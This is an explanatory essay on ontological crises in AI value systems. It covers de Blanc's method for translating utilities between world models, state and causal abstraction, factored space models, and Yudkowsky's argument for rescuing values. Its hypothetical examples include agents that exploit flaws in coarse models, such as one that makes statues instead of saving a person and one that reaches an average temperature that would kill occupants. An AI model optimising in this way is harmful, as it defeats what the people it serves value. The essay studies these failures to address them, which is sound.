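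$$\sum_x D\big(T_1^x\,\|\,\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi\big)+D\big(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi\big)+\sum_x D\big(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi\,T_1^x\phi^{-1}\big)+D\big(A_0\,\|\,A_1\phi^{-1}\big)$$

where the subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new. This version follows de Blanc's description in words. The formula printed in the paper has $\phi^{-1}A_0\phi$ and $\phi A_1\phi^{-1}$ in the two output terms, which cannot be right because the dimensions of those matrices do not match. Readings need no translation, since the agent has the same sensors throughout.

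In the forum discussion *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one commenter called the choice of divergence unmotivated and pointed out that the divergence is not symmetric. The objective as a whole is symmetric, though, because exchanging the two models, along with $\phi$ and $\phi^{-1}$, leaves it unchanged. The asymmetry still matters because the divergence becomes infinite whenever the approximation rules out something that is possible under the other model. Another commenter thought that looking for specific algorithms was premature at best, given how many hard philosophical problems the choice of an ontology involves.

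### What happens to goals in the corridor

de Blanc minimized the objective by hill-climbing, which starts from random matrices and keeps making small improvements until it finds no more. The search found several local optima. The best $\phi$ from ten runs was

| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
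| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two ends of the new corridor count as the two ends of the old one. The new second cell counts as the old second cell and the new fourth as the old third, while the new middle cell is split almost evenly between them. (The objective is the same for a mirror image of the corridor, so the small difference between 0.503 and 0.496 has no significance.)

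Multiplying a row of old utilities by this matrix gives the new ones. De Blanc reports only the first goal in this table, and the others follow from the same matrix.

| Goal | Utilities of the four old cells | Utilities of the five new cells |
|---|---|---|
| Stand at the right end | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Stand in the third cell | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0 |
| Keep away from the ends | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0.999, 1, 0 |
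| The further right the better | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 1.495, 2, 3 |

The first translation agrees with intuition. The only alternative de Blanc finds even faintly plausible is to stand one step short of the right end, because the corridor is longer than expected. The goals of staying away from the ends and of being as far right as possible also translate well.

The goal of standing in the third cell does not survive the translation. The fourth cell now has twice the utility of the third, so an agent that could stand still in either would choose the fourth. This agent can stand still only at the ends of the corridor, so it would move back and forth between the third and fourth cells, for an average utility of about 0.75.

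The algorithm chooses the fourth cell because it is next to the right end, as the old third cell was. This isn't obviously a mistake. The old third cell was two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. No cell in the new corridor has both distances, and a programmer who cared about either one would have written the same utility function. The new third cell is two steps from each end, so it resembles the old second cell to an agent walking right and the old third cell to an agent walking left.

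Suppose the programmer chose the third cell because it has a window. In the new corridor, the window is in the fourth cell if the extra cell is to its left, and in the third if the extra cell is to its right. Neither model includes windows, so comparing their structure couldn't show which cell has it. The agent's sensors identify the right end directly, so any map that moved it would make bad predictions and get a poor score. The sensors don't distinguish the middle cells from one another, and a goal that depends on one of them gets whatever value the best overall fit assigns it. The evidence that revealed the extra cell might also show where it is, but the algorithm uses only the two finished models.

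The simulation is also least accurate in the middle of the corridor. Suppose the agent is in the new second cell and uses the old model to predict the result of moving right. The new second cell translates to the old second cell, and moving right from there leads to the old third cell. $\phi^{-1}$ then translates the old third cell to the new fourth cell with probability 0.715 and to the new third cell with probability 0.283. The agent actually always arrives in the new third cell, and this error adds $-\ln 0.283\approx1.26$ to the objective.

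de Blanc observes that translating from either model to the other and back nearly recovers the initial information. This is true of the ends, but the new middle cell comes back as itself with probability only 0.276, and is likelier to come back as either of its neighbours (0.360 and 0.355). Some loss is unavoidable. Because the translation passes through only four states, the five probabilities of coming back to the same cell cannot add up to more than 4, and here they add up to about 3.71. (The paper also prints the product $\phi\phi^{-1}$, in which the entry 0.137 should be 0.001.)

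### Larger models and better algorithms

de Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and intractable for large ontologies, and hoped that it would lead others to work on the problem. The paper leaves open what to do if someone replaces the agent's sensors or motors, if the two models use time steps of different lengths, or if the states are continuous. It also gives no efficient way of finding maps between large, structured models. Four years later Soares called the paper a preliminary examination of a problem that remained open, and warned that the correspondence between a goal's ontology and reality might be "convoluted and full of edge cases".

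Later work has improved on the hill-climbing. Calo and colleagues study a bisimulation metric, which gives the distance between a state $x$ of one model and a state $y$ of another:

$$d(x,y)=(1-\gamma)\,|r(x)-r(y)|+\gamma\min_p\sum_{x',y'}p(x',y')\,d(x',y')$$

Here $r$ is a numerical label attached to each state, $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and $p$ ranges over the ways of pairing the possible next states of one model with those of the other. Two states are close if their labels are similar and their futures can be matched up closely. Calo and colleagues show that this metric is an optimal transport distance, which measures the least movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into another. It is therefore the solution of a linear program, so a search can't get stuck in an inferior local optimum. They also give a faster iterative method. However, their setting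 has no actions. Reinforcement learning researchers often use rewards as the labels, but an agent in an ontological crisis has no rewards for its new states, so it would have to use something like sensor readings.

The ambiguity about the third cell would remain even with better computation. Suppose the left end is labelled 0, the middle cells 0.5 and the right end 1, with $\gamma=0.9$. If the agent always walks right, the old third cell matches the new fourth cell exactly, at distance 0, and is 0.045 from the new third. If the agent always walks left, the old third cell matches the new third exactly and is about 0.041 from the new fourth.

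In *Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2019) work on a related problem at a larger scale. A robot watches a demonstrator with a different body or from a different viewpoint, and must learn which of its own states and actions correspond to the demonstrator's. They define a reduction as a map between two decision processes that preserves their dynamics and under which a choice is optimal whenever the choice it maps to is optimal. They prove that an optimal policy for one process can then be carried over to the other and remain optimal. They train neural networks to find such maps. Many maps may fit a single task, so they narrow them down with demonstrations of several tasks in both domains.

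That suggests a way to improve on de Blanc's method, which chooses $\phi$ without using any values. If people could show the agent what success looks like in the new model for a few simple goals, such as standing by the window, they could rule out many of the maps that fit the dynamics equally well. But this requires that the agent can already recognise some of its goals in the new ontology.

### Whether matching structure preserves values

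The method assumes that a new state should have the same value as the old state that played the same part in the old model. This assumption can fail even when the match is perfect. Suppose an agent values heads, and a coin lies under a cup that the agent can shake but not lift. Heads and tails behave identically, so a map that swaps them scores as well as one that doesn't, and both meet all three of de Blanc's requirements.

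*Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport* (2021) reports the same kind of limit for a method that lets one agent imitate another by comparing distances between states within each agent's own domain. The method recovers the optimal policy only up to isometries, which are transformations that leave all distances unchanged, such as reflections. In practice, running it with different random seeds can produce an optimal policy, but someone still has to recognise which of the resulting policies is optimal, and an agent that has lost track of its goal would struggle to do that.

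De Blanc's method also has trouble when a new state resembles nothing in the old model. Every column of $\phi$ adds up to 1, so the method must treat every new state as a mixture of old ones. It therefore cannot represent the ontological crises that *Embedded Agency* (2019) discusses, in which the better model lacks something that people value. And if a new state produces a reading to which the old model gave probability zero in every state, the objective is infinite for every possible $\phi$ and cannot rank them. Designers could prevent this by giving every reading a small probability in the old model, but the reading would then help little in classifying the new state.

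Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, propose a simpler rule for an agent that reaches a state it didn't know existed. The agent initially gives the new state the average value of all the states it knows. For the corridor agent whose goal is to stand at the right end, a newly discovered side room would start at 0.25. They prove that the agent still learns efficiently if, with high probability, unknown states are no more valuable than the average known state, an assumption they call the homeland condition. But their agent receives real rewards in the new state, so it corrects a bad initial guess. An agent that has only a translated utility function gets no such correction, and for it the homeland condition would amount to a moral claim that unfamiliar things are rarely better than familiar ones.

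The opposite difficulty is that the new model may contain distinctions that the old one lacked. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (2019) considers an agent that discovers a new variable while it is learning. Its records of past states contain no value for that variable, so it has to estimate the missing values or set those records aside whenever the variable matters. The old utility function has the same gap. If the right end of the corridor turns out to have a sunny spot and a draughty one, and both count as the old right end, $U'$ gives both a utility of 1. The agent will be indifferent between them even if the people it works for would strongly prefer one. A designer could add a rule, such as giving nearby states similar utilities, but that rule would be a further judgement about values that does not follow from either model.

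*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* avoids translation by defining rewards on the observable consequences of a state, which every ontology has to predict. It leaves open how to extend a reward function written for one particular ontology. According to the paper, there is no apparent reason why de Blanc's map should produce a reward function of the right kind. For example, if no experiment can distinguish a state from an even gamble between two others, the state's reward should be the average of theirs, but the objective does not guarantee this.

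### From people to atoms

A miniature version of the person example is simple enough to solve exactly. Let the old model have two states, "person present" and "person absent", and let the agent's camera show a human shape in the first and none in the second. The new model has four states: a living person, a statue, a mind running in a computer, and an empty room. The camera shows a human shape in the first two. The agent's only action is to wait, which changes nothing. The best map is then

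$$\phi=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Any other $\phi$ would make the second term of the objective positive, while the remaining terms are already as small as they can be. If the old utility function assigned 1 to a person and 0 to an absence, the translated one assigns 1 to both the living person and the statue, and 0 to the mind in the computer. A richer old model would do better. If it included the fact that people answer questions, the statue would be a poor match for a person, although a sufficiently convincing robot would still be a good one.

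In principle, then, the agent would recognise someone sitting in a chair, but it could not carry out the calculation. Even if each of the person's $10^{28}$ atoms could be in only two conditions, the new model would have $2^{10^{28}}$ states, and $\phi$ needs a column for each. The atomic model would also need far shorter time steps than a model of people moving about a room.

For someone in an irreversible coma, who looks like other people but does not respond as they do, $\phi$ would probably give a fraction, such as 0.5. The agent would treat this as half the value of a person, but the number would measure only how well the patient fits the old model's two categories. It would also depend on arbitrary details of the agent's design. The objective adds up errors over all the actions, so giving the agent a second button that does the same thing as the first would double the weight of that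 action and could change the value the agent assigns to the patient.

The method also gives an answer for the agent that valued saved souls. Suppose that in its old model, baptism turns an unsaved soul into a saved one and nothing else affects souls. Its new model has no souls, but records whether anyone has poured water over a person's head in a certain ceremony. The unbaptised and baptised states of the new model are related exactly as the unsaved and saved states of the old one were, so $\phi$ must match them up to meet the second requirement. The agent would keep baptising people and would value the ceremony as much as it had valued salvation.

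## Utilities on models with several levels of detail

De Blanc's agent replaces its old model and then has to translate its utility function into the new one. It could instead keep the old model, in which its goal already makes sense, and add the new one. It would then have one description of the world in terms of people and another in terms of atoms, and would use whichever suited the task.

Any real agent needs to describe the world at several levels of detail, because it is much smaller than the world. A litre of gas contains some $10^{22}$ particles. Yudkowsky calls the solution a multi-level map. An agent designing an aircraft would represent the wings as shapes when calculating lift, and would think about atoms for chemical questions such as whether the metal will corrode. It would know that the wings consist of atoms even when it wasn't modeling the atoms. The levels need not form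 a single hierarchy. An agent might group people into families for one purpose and into companies for another, though neither kind of group is made up of the other.

According to *Embedded Agency*, everything humans value exists only in high-level models. Someone who wants a friend to recover from an illness has no preferences about the positions of particular atoms. An advantage is that values not defined at the low level can survive a radical change in the low-level model. *Embedded Agency* leaves open what should happen to values when the high-level model itself changes radically, as it does for someone who stops believing in souls.

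Standard probability theory provides little guidance on how the levels fit together. An agent with a multi-level map is like one that has several Bayesian networks of differing accuracy. It mostly uses the networks that need less computation, and must decide when to switch to a more accurate one. The networks will sometimes contradict each other. A contradiction may be harmless, since the simpler networks are only approximations, or it may mean that one of the networks needs revising. To tell which, the agent needs a standard for when a coarse model is correct, or nearly correct, relative to a fine one.

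### Merging states that are nearly alike

Reinforcement learning offers a way to judge a coarse model by how well the agent acts when it plans with that model. The fine model is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and a reward between 0 and 1 for each action in each state. A discount factor $\gamma$ makes a reward one step later worth $\gamma$ times as much as the same reward now. A state abstraction is a function $\phi$ that assigns every fine state to a coarse one. The reward and transition probabilities for an action in a coarse state are weighted averages of those in the fine states merged there. The agent works out the best policy for the coarse model and follows it in the real world. The coarse model is good enough if the agent loses no reward by doing this.

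The dissertation *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of an agent walking down a wide, empty hallway towards an exit at the far end. The agent's side-to-side position makes no difference, so it can merge all the positions in each row. In a similar grid of ten rows and four columns, merging reduces 40 states to 10 without any loss.

Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the total discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. Merging states is always safe if they have the same $Q^*$ for every action. It is not always safe if they merely have the same best action. But in a realistic world hardly any two states have exactly the same values, so Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, consider merging states whose values differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every action. They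 prove that the resulting policy, $\pi$, satisfies

$$V^*(s)-V^{\pi}(s)\le\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

in every state $s$, where $V^*$ is the value of acting optimally and $V^\pi$ the value of following $\pi$.

In the proof, each coarse state stands in for fine states whose values differ by up to $\varepsilon$. This error recurs at every later step, discounted by $\gamma$ each time, so the coarse estimate of an action's value can be wrong by up to $\varepsilon(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)=\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The agent may overrate the action it picks by that much and underrate the best one by the same amount, so a single choice can lose up to $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in value. Summing the discounted losses over all steps gives a total loss of up to $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$.

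With $\gamma=0.95$, the most an agent can earn is $1/(1-0.95)=20$, and the bound is $800\varepsilon$.

| Difference between merged states ($\varepsilon$) | Largest error in an action's value | Largest loss from one choice | Largest total loss | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.8 | 4% |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 8 | 40% |
| 0.025 | 0.5 | 1 | 20 | 100% |

An $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 is a two-thousandth of the possible range of values, yet the agent could lose up to 40% of the maximum possible reward. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.025 or more, the bound guarantees nothing. The bound is looser for agents that plan further ahead. With $\gamma=0.99$, the maximum is 100, and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 gives a bound of 200.

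These are worst cases, and Abel and colleagues found much smaller losses in five test problems, all with $\gamma=0.95$. In a problem where a taxi collects and delivers passengers, the agent lost nothing until $\varepsilon$ reached about 0.025. Its performance then fell sharply, because the merged states no longer contained the information needed to complete the task, and an incomplete task earned no reward. In a random problem with 100 states and many nearly optimal policies, performance declined smoothly.

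To build these abstractions, however, Abel and colleagues first solved each problem exactly, and an agent that already knew $Q^*$ would have no need of a coarse model. It could instead merge states with similar rewards and transition probabilities, which it can estimate without knowing the solution. The bound for that method is much weaker:

$$\frac{2\varepsilon\,\big(1+\gamma(n-1)\big)}{(1-\gamma)^3}$$

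where $n$ is the number of fine states. With 100 states and $\gamma=0.95$, it guarantees nothing once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 0.000013.

The method also assumes that the agent's values are settled. $Q^*$ depends on the reward function, so states that are safe to merge for one goal may not be for another. If there were flowers along one side of the hallway and the agent's owner cared about them, the agent could no longer ignore its side-to-side position. An agent that is still learning what people want may already have merged states that they would want it to distinguish.

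Borderline cases raise another difficulty, because being within $\varepsilon$ is not transitive. If state A is within $\varepsilon$ of B, and B is within $\varepsilon$ of C, A and C can still differ by as much as $2\varepsilon$. The agent could merge B with either neighbour, and its choice may depend on the order in which it considers them. (Abel and colleagues randomised the order in their experiments.) An embryo hardly changes from one hour to the next, but over enough hours a single cell becomes a child. Rounding values to fixed bands makes the grouping unique, but it puts a sharp boundary between states that are almost the same.

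### Predicting the effects of interventions

Research on causal abstraction studies whether a coarse model correctly predicts the effects of interventions, whatever the goal of the person intervening. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) gives cholesterol as an example. Doctors once treated the total amount of cholesterol in the blood as a cause of heart disease. Some trials found that diets that raised it increased the risk, and others found the opposite. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL. According to the consensus the paper cites, LDL raises the risk and HDL lowers it. Raising total cholesterol by 20 points therefore has no definite effect on the risk, because the result depends on which kind the diet raises.

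Their definition of an exact transformation rules out such variables. A function $\tau$ turns each fine state into a coarse one, and a function $\omega$ turns each fine intervention into a coarse one. The coarse model $Y$ is an exact transformation of the fine model $X$ if

$$\tau\big(P_X^{\,do(i)}\big)=P_Y^{\,do(\omega(i))}\quad\text{for every allowed intervention } i$$

The left side is the result of intervening in the fine model and then summarising, and the right side is the result of making the corresponding intervention directly in the coarse model. For a gas, changing the motions of all the molecules and then calculating the temperature and pressure must give the same values as heating the gas in a model that contains only temperature and pressure. The function $\omega$ must also preserve order, which means that if one fine intervention can follow another without undoing it, the same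 must be true of their coarse versions.

Rubenstein and colleagues prove that averages can meet this standard. Suppose $n$ fine causes have linear effects on $m$ fine outcomes. If every cause has the same total effect $a$ on the outcomes, a model containing only the average cause and the average outcome is exact. (Raising the average cause by one unit raises the average outcome by $an/m$. The paper prints $a/m$, omitting the factor of $n$.) LDL and HDL have opposite effects on heart disease, so their total fails the condition.

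Exactness holds only for the interventions on the list. Rubenstein and colleagues point out that their examples would stop being exact if the list were longer. So an agent's concept of a person may predict the results of everything the agent can do today, such as talking to people, feeding them or opening doors for them, but fail when the agent becomes capable of altering individual brain cells.

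Most useful models are inexact even for a fixed list. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, give the example of El Niño, a climate pattern that summarises wind speeds and sea temperatures at many points across the Pacific. A model built from such summaries gives useful predictions that are never quite right. Beckers and colleagues measure how far off a coarse model is by comparing the two routes to a coarse prediction. Write $M_L(c,i)$ for the outcome that the fine model predicts when someone makes intervention $i$ under background conditions $c$, and $M_H$ for the coarse model. The coarse model is an approximate abstraction with error $\alpha$ if

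$$d\Big(\tau\big(M_L(c,i)\big),\;M_H\big(\tau_U(c),\omega(i)\big)\Big)\le\alpha$$

for every allowed intervention and all background conditions, where $\tau_U$ is the best available translation of those conditions and $d$ measures the distance between two coarse states. An error of 0 gives back an exact abstraction.

Beckers and colleagues leave the choice of $d$ to whoever uses the model. A researcher who doesn't care about people's height can give height a weight of zero, so that errors about height don't count. Similarly, a coarse model of a hospital that never predicts whether patients are in pain can have an error of 0 if $d$ ignores pain. Whether a model is "nearly correct" thus depends on what someone considers important, and an agent that hasn't yet learned people's values doesn't know which measure to use.

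The fine model may be slightly wrong too. Beckers and colleagues show that if its predictions are within $\alpha$ of the truth, an exact abstraction of it is within $k\alpha$ of the truth, where $k$ is the largest factor by which $\tau$ magnifies the fine model's prediction errors. For temperature, $k$ is small because misplacing a few molecules hardly changes an average. For a variable like "alive", $k$ may be very large, because a small chemical difference can determine whether a substance cures someone or kills them.

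### One model for particles and temperature

Rubenstein, Beckers and their colleagues keep the levels in separate models with a map between them. When Yudkowsky described multi-level maps, nobody had proposed a way to do probability theory with them, even for an agent with unlimited computing power. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) provides part of such a method by putting variables from every level into a single model.

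A causal graph, the usual tool, can't represent a system at several levels of detail at once. Let $X$ be the energies of all the particles in a gas, $Y$ their average, and $Z$ a thermometer reading, which equals $Y$ plus some random error. Anyone who knows the average learns nothing more about the reading from the individual energies, so $X$ and $Z$ are independent given $Y$. The energies determine the average, so $Y$ and $Z$ are independent given $X$. In a causal graph, these two facts together would imply that the reading is independent of both the energies and their average, so no graph can represent all three variables correctly. The problem arises because $Y$ is an exact function of $X$, and every coarse variable is an exact function of finer ones.

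A factored space model starts from a set of independent sources of randomness, called factors. Every variable at every level is a function of these factors, and a variable's history is the smallest set of factors that determines it. Two variables are structurally independent if their histories share no factors. Suppose the gas has three particles, with one factor for the energy of each and a fourth for the thermometer's error.

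| Variable | History |
|---|---|
| Energy of the first particle | 1 |
| Average energy | 1, 2, 3 |
| Thermometer reading | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

In the model, two variables are conditionally independent if they depend on no common factor once something else is known. Given the average, the reading depends only on factor 4 and the energies only on factors 1 to 3, so the model correctly makes them independent. Given all the energies, the average is fixed and depends on no factors, so the model correctly makes it independent of the reading. Histories also give an order in time, because a variable whose history is contained in another's is never settled after it.

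Garrabrant and colleagues prove that two variables are structurally independent exactly when they are statistically independent whatever probabilities the factors have. This excludes coincidences. If someone tosses two fair coins, the first coin gives no information about whether the two will match, but only because the second coin is exactly fair. If the second came up heads 51% of the time, the first would give a little information. (The paper puts the bias on the first coin, which would leave the two independent.)

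For an agent with values, the benefit is that a coarse utility function is defined on fine outcomes from the start. If $\omega$ is now a complete fine description of the world and $N(\omega)$ the number of people in it, then

$$U(\omega)=u\big(N(\omega)\big)$$

gives every arrangement of atoms a utility. The agent also can't count someone once as a person and again as thirty trillion cells, because the cells affect the utility only through $N$. The framework does not specify which function $N$ is, though, or when an agent with limited computing power should switch from one level to another. Garrabrant and colleagues' theory also covers only finite spaces. They mention interpreting neural networks as a use they are interested in but have not developed.

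### How optimisation exploits disagreements between levels

An agent often has to plan at a different level of detail from the one at which its goal is stated. Suppose its goal is an average room temperature of 70°F, and it plans in terms of molecules. One plan that would meet this goal is to cool nine tenths of the air to −10°F and heat the rest to 790°F, which would kill anyone in the room.

Beckers and colleagues give a room like this, with one corner superheated and the rest frozen, as a reason not to always judge a coarse model by its worst case. Nobody who sets a thermostat wants such a room, and a heater with a fan is very unlikely to produce one. They therefore propose an intervention distribution, which gives the probability of each fine-level way of carrying out a coarse instruction, and judge the coarse model by its average error under that distribution. This works well for a heater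 but fails for an agent that searches through all the ways of reaching 70°F for the cheapest, because the agent may choose a method that was very improbable under the distribution.

The reverse arrangement, where the goal is stated in fine terms but the agent plans in coarse ones, has a different problem. Suppose the fine utility function assigns 1 to each living person and 0 to each statue, but the coarse model merges both into "human figure". In the agent's experience, 999 of every 1,000 figures were alive, so the coarse model assigns each figure a value of 0.999. The average error over those figures is about 0.002. Now suppose the agent can spend its budget either on saving one person or on making ten statues.

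| Plan | Utility according to the coarse model | Actual utility |
|---|---|---|
| Save one person | 0.999 | 1 |
| Make ten statues | 9.99 | 0 |

The agent makes the statues. Its coarse model was accurate about the world as the agent found it, but planning led the agent to the one kind of case where the model was badly wrong. Abel and colleagues' condition would have ruled out the merger, because it limits the largest difference between merged states, however rare those states are.

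*Embedded Agency* treats this as an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once someone optimises for it. Part of the effect is statistical. Suppose many plans are equally good and the coarse model's estimates of them have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The more plans the agent compares, the more it overrates the one that looks best, on average by about 1.5 for ten plans, 3.2 for a thousand, and 4.9 for a million.

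An agent that knows how its errors are distributed can correct for this. In an example from *Embedded Agency*, true values vary with a standard deviation of 1, and each estimate is either 10 too high or 10 too low. An estimate of 10.5 almost certainly means a true value of 0.5, since a true value of 20.5 is practically impossible. But the agent can only make this correction if it has a reliable description of its errors. The statues are a harder case, which *Embedded Agency* calls extremal. The search leaves the range in which the measure was reliable, and a weaker search may give no warning that this will happen.

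One response is to search less, as a quantilizer does. It starts from a distribution of plans that people trust and picks at random from the best-looking fraction $f$ of them. If the coarse model's average error under the trusted distribution is at most $c$, the expected overestimate is at most $c/f$. With $c=0.002$, this bound is 0.2 when picking from the top 1% of plans and 20 when picking from the top 0.01%. *Embedded Agency* objects that it is unclear where the trusted distribution would come from, and that lowering $f$ may seem to improve results until a sudden failure.

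A worst-case bound holds no matter how hard the agent searches. If a coarse model is within $\alpha$ of the truth for every allowed intervention, and utility changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance between coarse states, then the plan that looks best in the coarse model is at most $2L\alpha$ worse than the best one available. However, the guarantee covers only allowed interventions, and the list of those would have to be long to include cases like the room at 790°F.

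### One name for several problems

These tools all assume that some function from fine states to coarse ones exists. Pärnpuu argues that this is only sometimes true, and that "ontology identification" covers several problems that need different methods. One group concerns granularity, where the agent describes the same environment in more or less detail. The easiest cases have bridge laws, which identify a category in one theory with a category in another, as physicists identify heat with the motion of molecules. Pain is harder because different patterns of brain activity can produce it in different people, so no single pattern can define it.

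The hardest cases are incommensurable theories. Following the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, Pärnpuu gives the example of Newton's mechanics and Einstein's relativity. Both describe the motion of the planets well, but concepts such as mass mean different things in each, and collecting more data will not turn one concept into the other. An agent whose goal mentioned mass would have to understand both theories well enough to reinterpret the goal.

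Other problems arise when the context changes but the level of detail does not. An agent that drives people to work to promote economic growth might learn astronomy and conclude that one commute makes no difference on the scale of the universe. It should ignore what it has learned about the universe when choosing what to do. But a language program that handles only letters should change its methods when it discovers punctuation. Pärnpuu suggests that an agent could simulate both options and keep the one that serves its original goal better. Social context raises a different problem because people change what their words mean. The word "person" once excluded slaves in many societies, so a machine built then to protect persons would have been a disaster by today's standards.

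The thesis is a philosophical argument without experiments, and Pärnpuu grants that most real cases mix several of these problems and that a single theory may eventually cover them all. Separating the problems still helps show which ones abstraction can solve. A function $\tau$ can assign many fine states to one coarse state, so in principle it can handle pain that arises differently in different brains, although someone still has to find the function. If two theories are incommensurable, there may be no such function. A better map between atoms and people also would not have enabled a machine to recognize that slaves were persons.

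### Keeping people as a level

In the person example, an AI with a multi-level map would adopt the atomic model and keep the one that contains people. To recognise someone sitting in a chair, it could use its old model and its camera, without calculating anything about $10^{28}$ atoms. This is a large practical advantage over de Blanc's translation, which has to give a value to every possible arrangement of the atoms. The AI would use the atomic model only for questions it can't answer with the old one, such as how a new drug will affect the person.

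Those questions still require a function from atoms to people, because the AI has to know which chemical outcomes count as the person being alive and well. The AI can use causal abstraction to test candidate functions. If the coarse model predicts that people answer when someone speaks to them and eat when they are hungry, the atomic model should predict the same of whatever the function identifies as a person. This test rules out functions that count statues as people, but it still allows functions that count sufficiently convincing robots as people.

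For a patient in an irreversible coma, the coarse model predicts an answer to a question, while the atomic model predicts silence. The AI can make the models agree by deciding that the patient is not a person, or by dividing people into those who can respond and those who can't and continuing to value both. Either change makes the AI's predictions of the patient's behaviour equally accurate, but the two lead it to treat the patient very differently. The AI can therefore use the size of the error to detect a problem with its concept of a person, but not to choose between the changes.

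This approach handles souls no better than de Blanc's method does. As long as a saved soul has no effects in the old model, $\tau$ can count a soul as saved whenever a baptism has occurred. Every intervention then gives matching results at both levels, so the coarse model is exact. The AI could keep believing in souls indefinitely, because no experiment with atoms would contradict that belief.

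## Valuing things that turn out to be made of parts

De Blanc's translation and the multi-level map both assume that an agent that valued a person should value the atoms that make up that person. *Rescuing the utility function*, an Arbital essay by Yudkowsky, argues that if X turns out to consist of Y, people should by default feel about Y as they felt about X. It rejects the conclusion that if there are only atoms, there was never anything to value.

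The name is an analogy with "saving the phenomena", the rule that a new scientific theory still has to account for the old observations. Astronomers who put the Sun at the centre still had to explain why it appears to rise every morning. Yudkowsky thinks that a new theory of what things consist of should likewise leave people's values as they were, unless they have some further reason to change them. This is a claim about how people ought to respond, and many respond differently.

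### A species that valued warmth

Yudkowsky imagines a species that values warmth for its own sake. Its members want the world around them to really be warm, not just to believe it is, much as people want their friends to really be happy. Scientists then propose that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Members of the species try to imagine this, but the thought of bouncing particles doesn't feel warm, however fast the particles move. They reject the theory, but scientists later prove it.

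They might now despair, concluding that the universe has no real heat and that fast particles only make the nerves produce a sensation of it. Or they might decide that heat was moving particles all along, so a warm bath has as much heat as it ever did.

Physics alone doesn't justify the despair. It shows that heat is not a basic ingredient of the universe, but someone who concludes that "there is really no such thing as heat" is also judging that only basic heat could be worth having. The missing feeling is not evidence for that judgement, because emotions respond to the mind's built-in picture of the world, in which warmth has no parts. Nobody had any reason to expect the lowest level of physics to match that picture, and a species that insisted on a match would have been disappointed by almost any physics it discovered.

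A being that could edit its own emotions would attach them to the new description. People can't do that, so Yudkowsky suggests they make a habit of imagining warmth whenever they imagine fast particles.

Heat is an easy case because people can see how the motion of particles does everything that heat does. Fast particles pass on some of their speed when they hit slower ones, so heat flows from hot things to cold things. Water molecules that vibrate hard enough break the bonds that hold them together as ice. Minds are a harder case. People understood heat long before they had any idea how parts without minds could play chess. Yudkowsky says the same argument should apply even when the connection is too complicated to visualise. That seems right once someone has established the connection, but the argument doesn't help to establish it.

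### Why consistency cannot settle the matter

Arbital compares three agents. The first is confused because it has feelings about warmth but also has a theory in which nothing is warm at the lowest level, and it wants to resolve the tension. The second no longer values warmth at all. The third values the motion of particles in the way the confused agent valued warmth.

A numerical example shows why neither of the two settled agents would want to become the other. Suppose each has ten units of effort to divide between heating things and making music. Both value a unit of music at 1. A unit of heating is worth 2 to the agent that values particle motion and 0 to the agent that has dropped warmth.

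| Future self | What it produces | Score by the agent that dropped warmth | Score by the agent that values particle motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has dropped warmth | 10 units of music | 10 | 10 |
| Values particle motion | 10 units of heating | 0 | 20 |

Both agents are consistent, and each gives the higher score to a future self that shares its values, so each would stay as it is, like the realistic agents that Everitt and colleagues studied. The confused agent's desire for consistency gives it a reason to change, but either alternative would satisfy that desire equally well.

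Yudkowsky therefore appeals to intuitions the confused agent still has, mainly that it isn't sensible to end up with a utility function that is zero everywhere. This won't persuade an agent that has already stopped valuing warmth, just as an argument for valuing paperclips wouldn't persuade a human. But that agent's indifference is no reason for the confused agent to stop valuing warmth too.

The argument may look circular because it concludes that people *should* rescue their values, and "should" is itself one of the concepts with no basic counterpart in physics. Yudkowsky accepts the loop and calls it self-consistent, since people using the confused notion of "should" would conclude that they should keep such notions, and they would conclude the same using the clarified one. However, giving up on values is also a stable position, so the case for rescuing them depends entirely on how appealing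 it seems to someone who hasn't yet decided.

Humans have some protection against deciding badly, because a person who becomes convinced that nothing matters still has their old feelings, which may lead them to reconsider. An AI that deleted the relevant part of its utility function would have nothing left that could make it reconsider.

### Concepts that cover two things, or none

Suppose the species had used the same word for the warmth of a fireplace and the "heat" of a chili pepper, and had valued both. It then learns that only the fireplace involves fast particles. By default, both physical kinds inherit the old value. But now that the members know the difference, they might decide that they never cared about peppers in the same way. The principle allows this as a reason to depart from the default, but it includes no rule for when such a reason is good enough.

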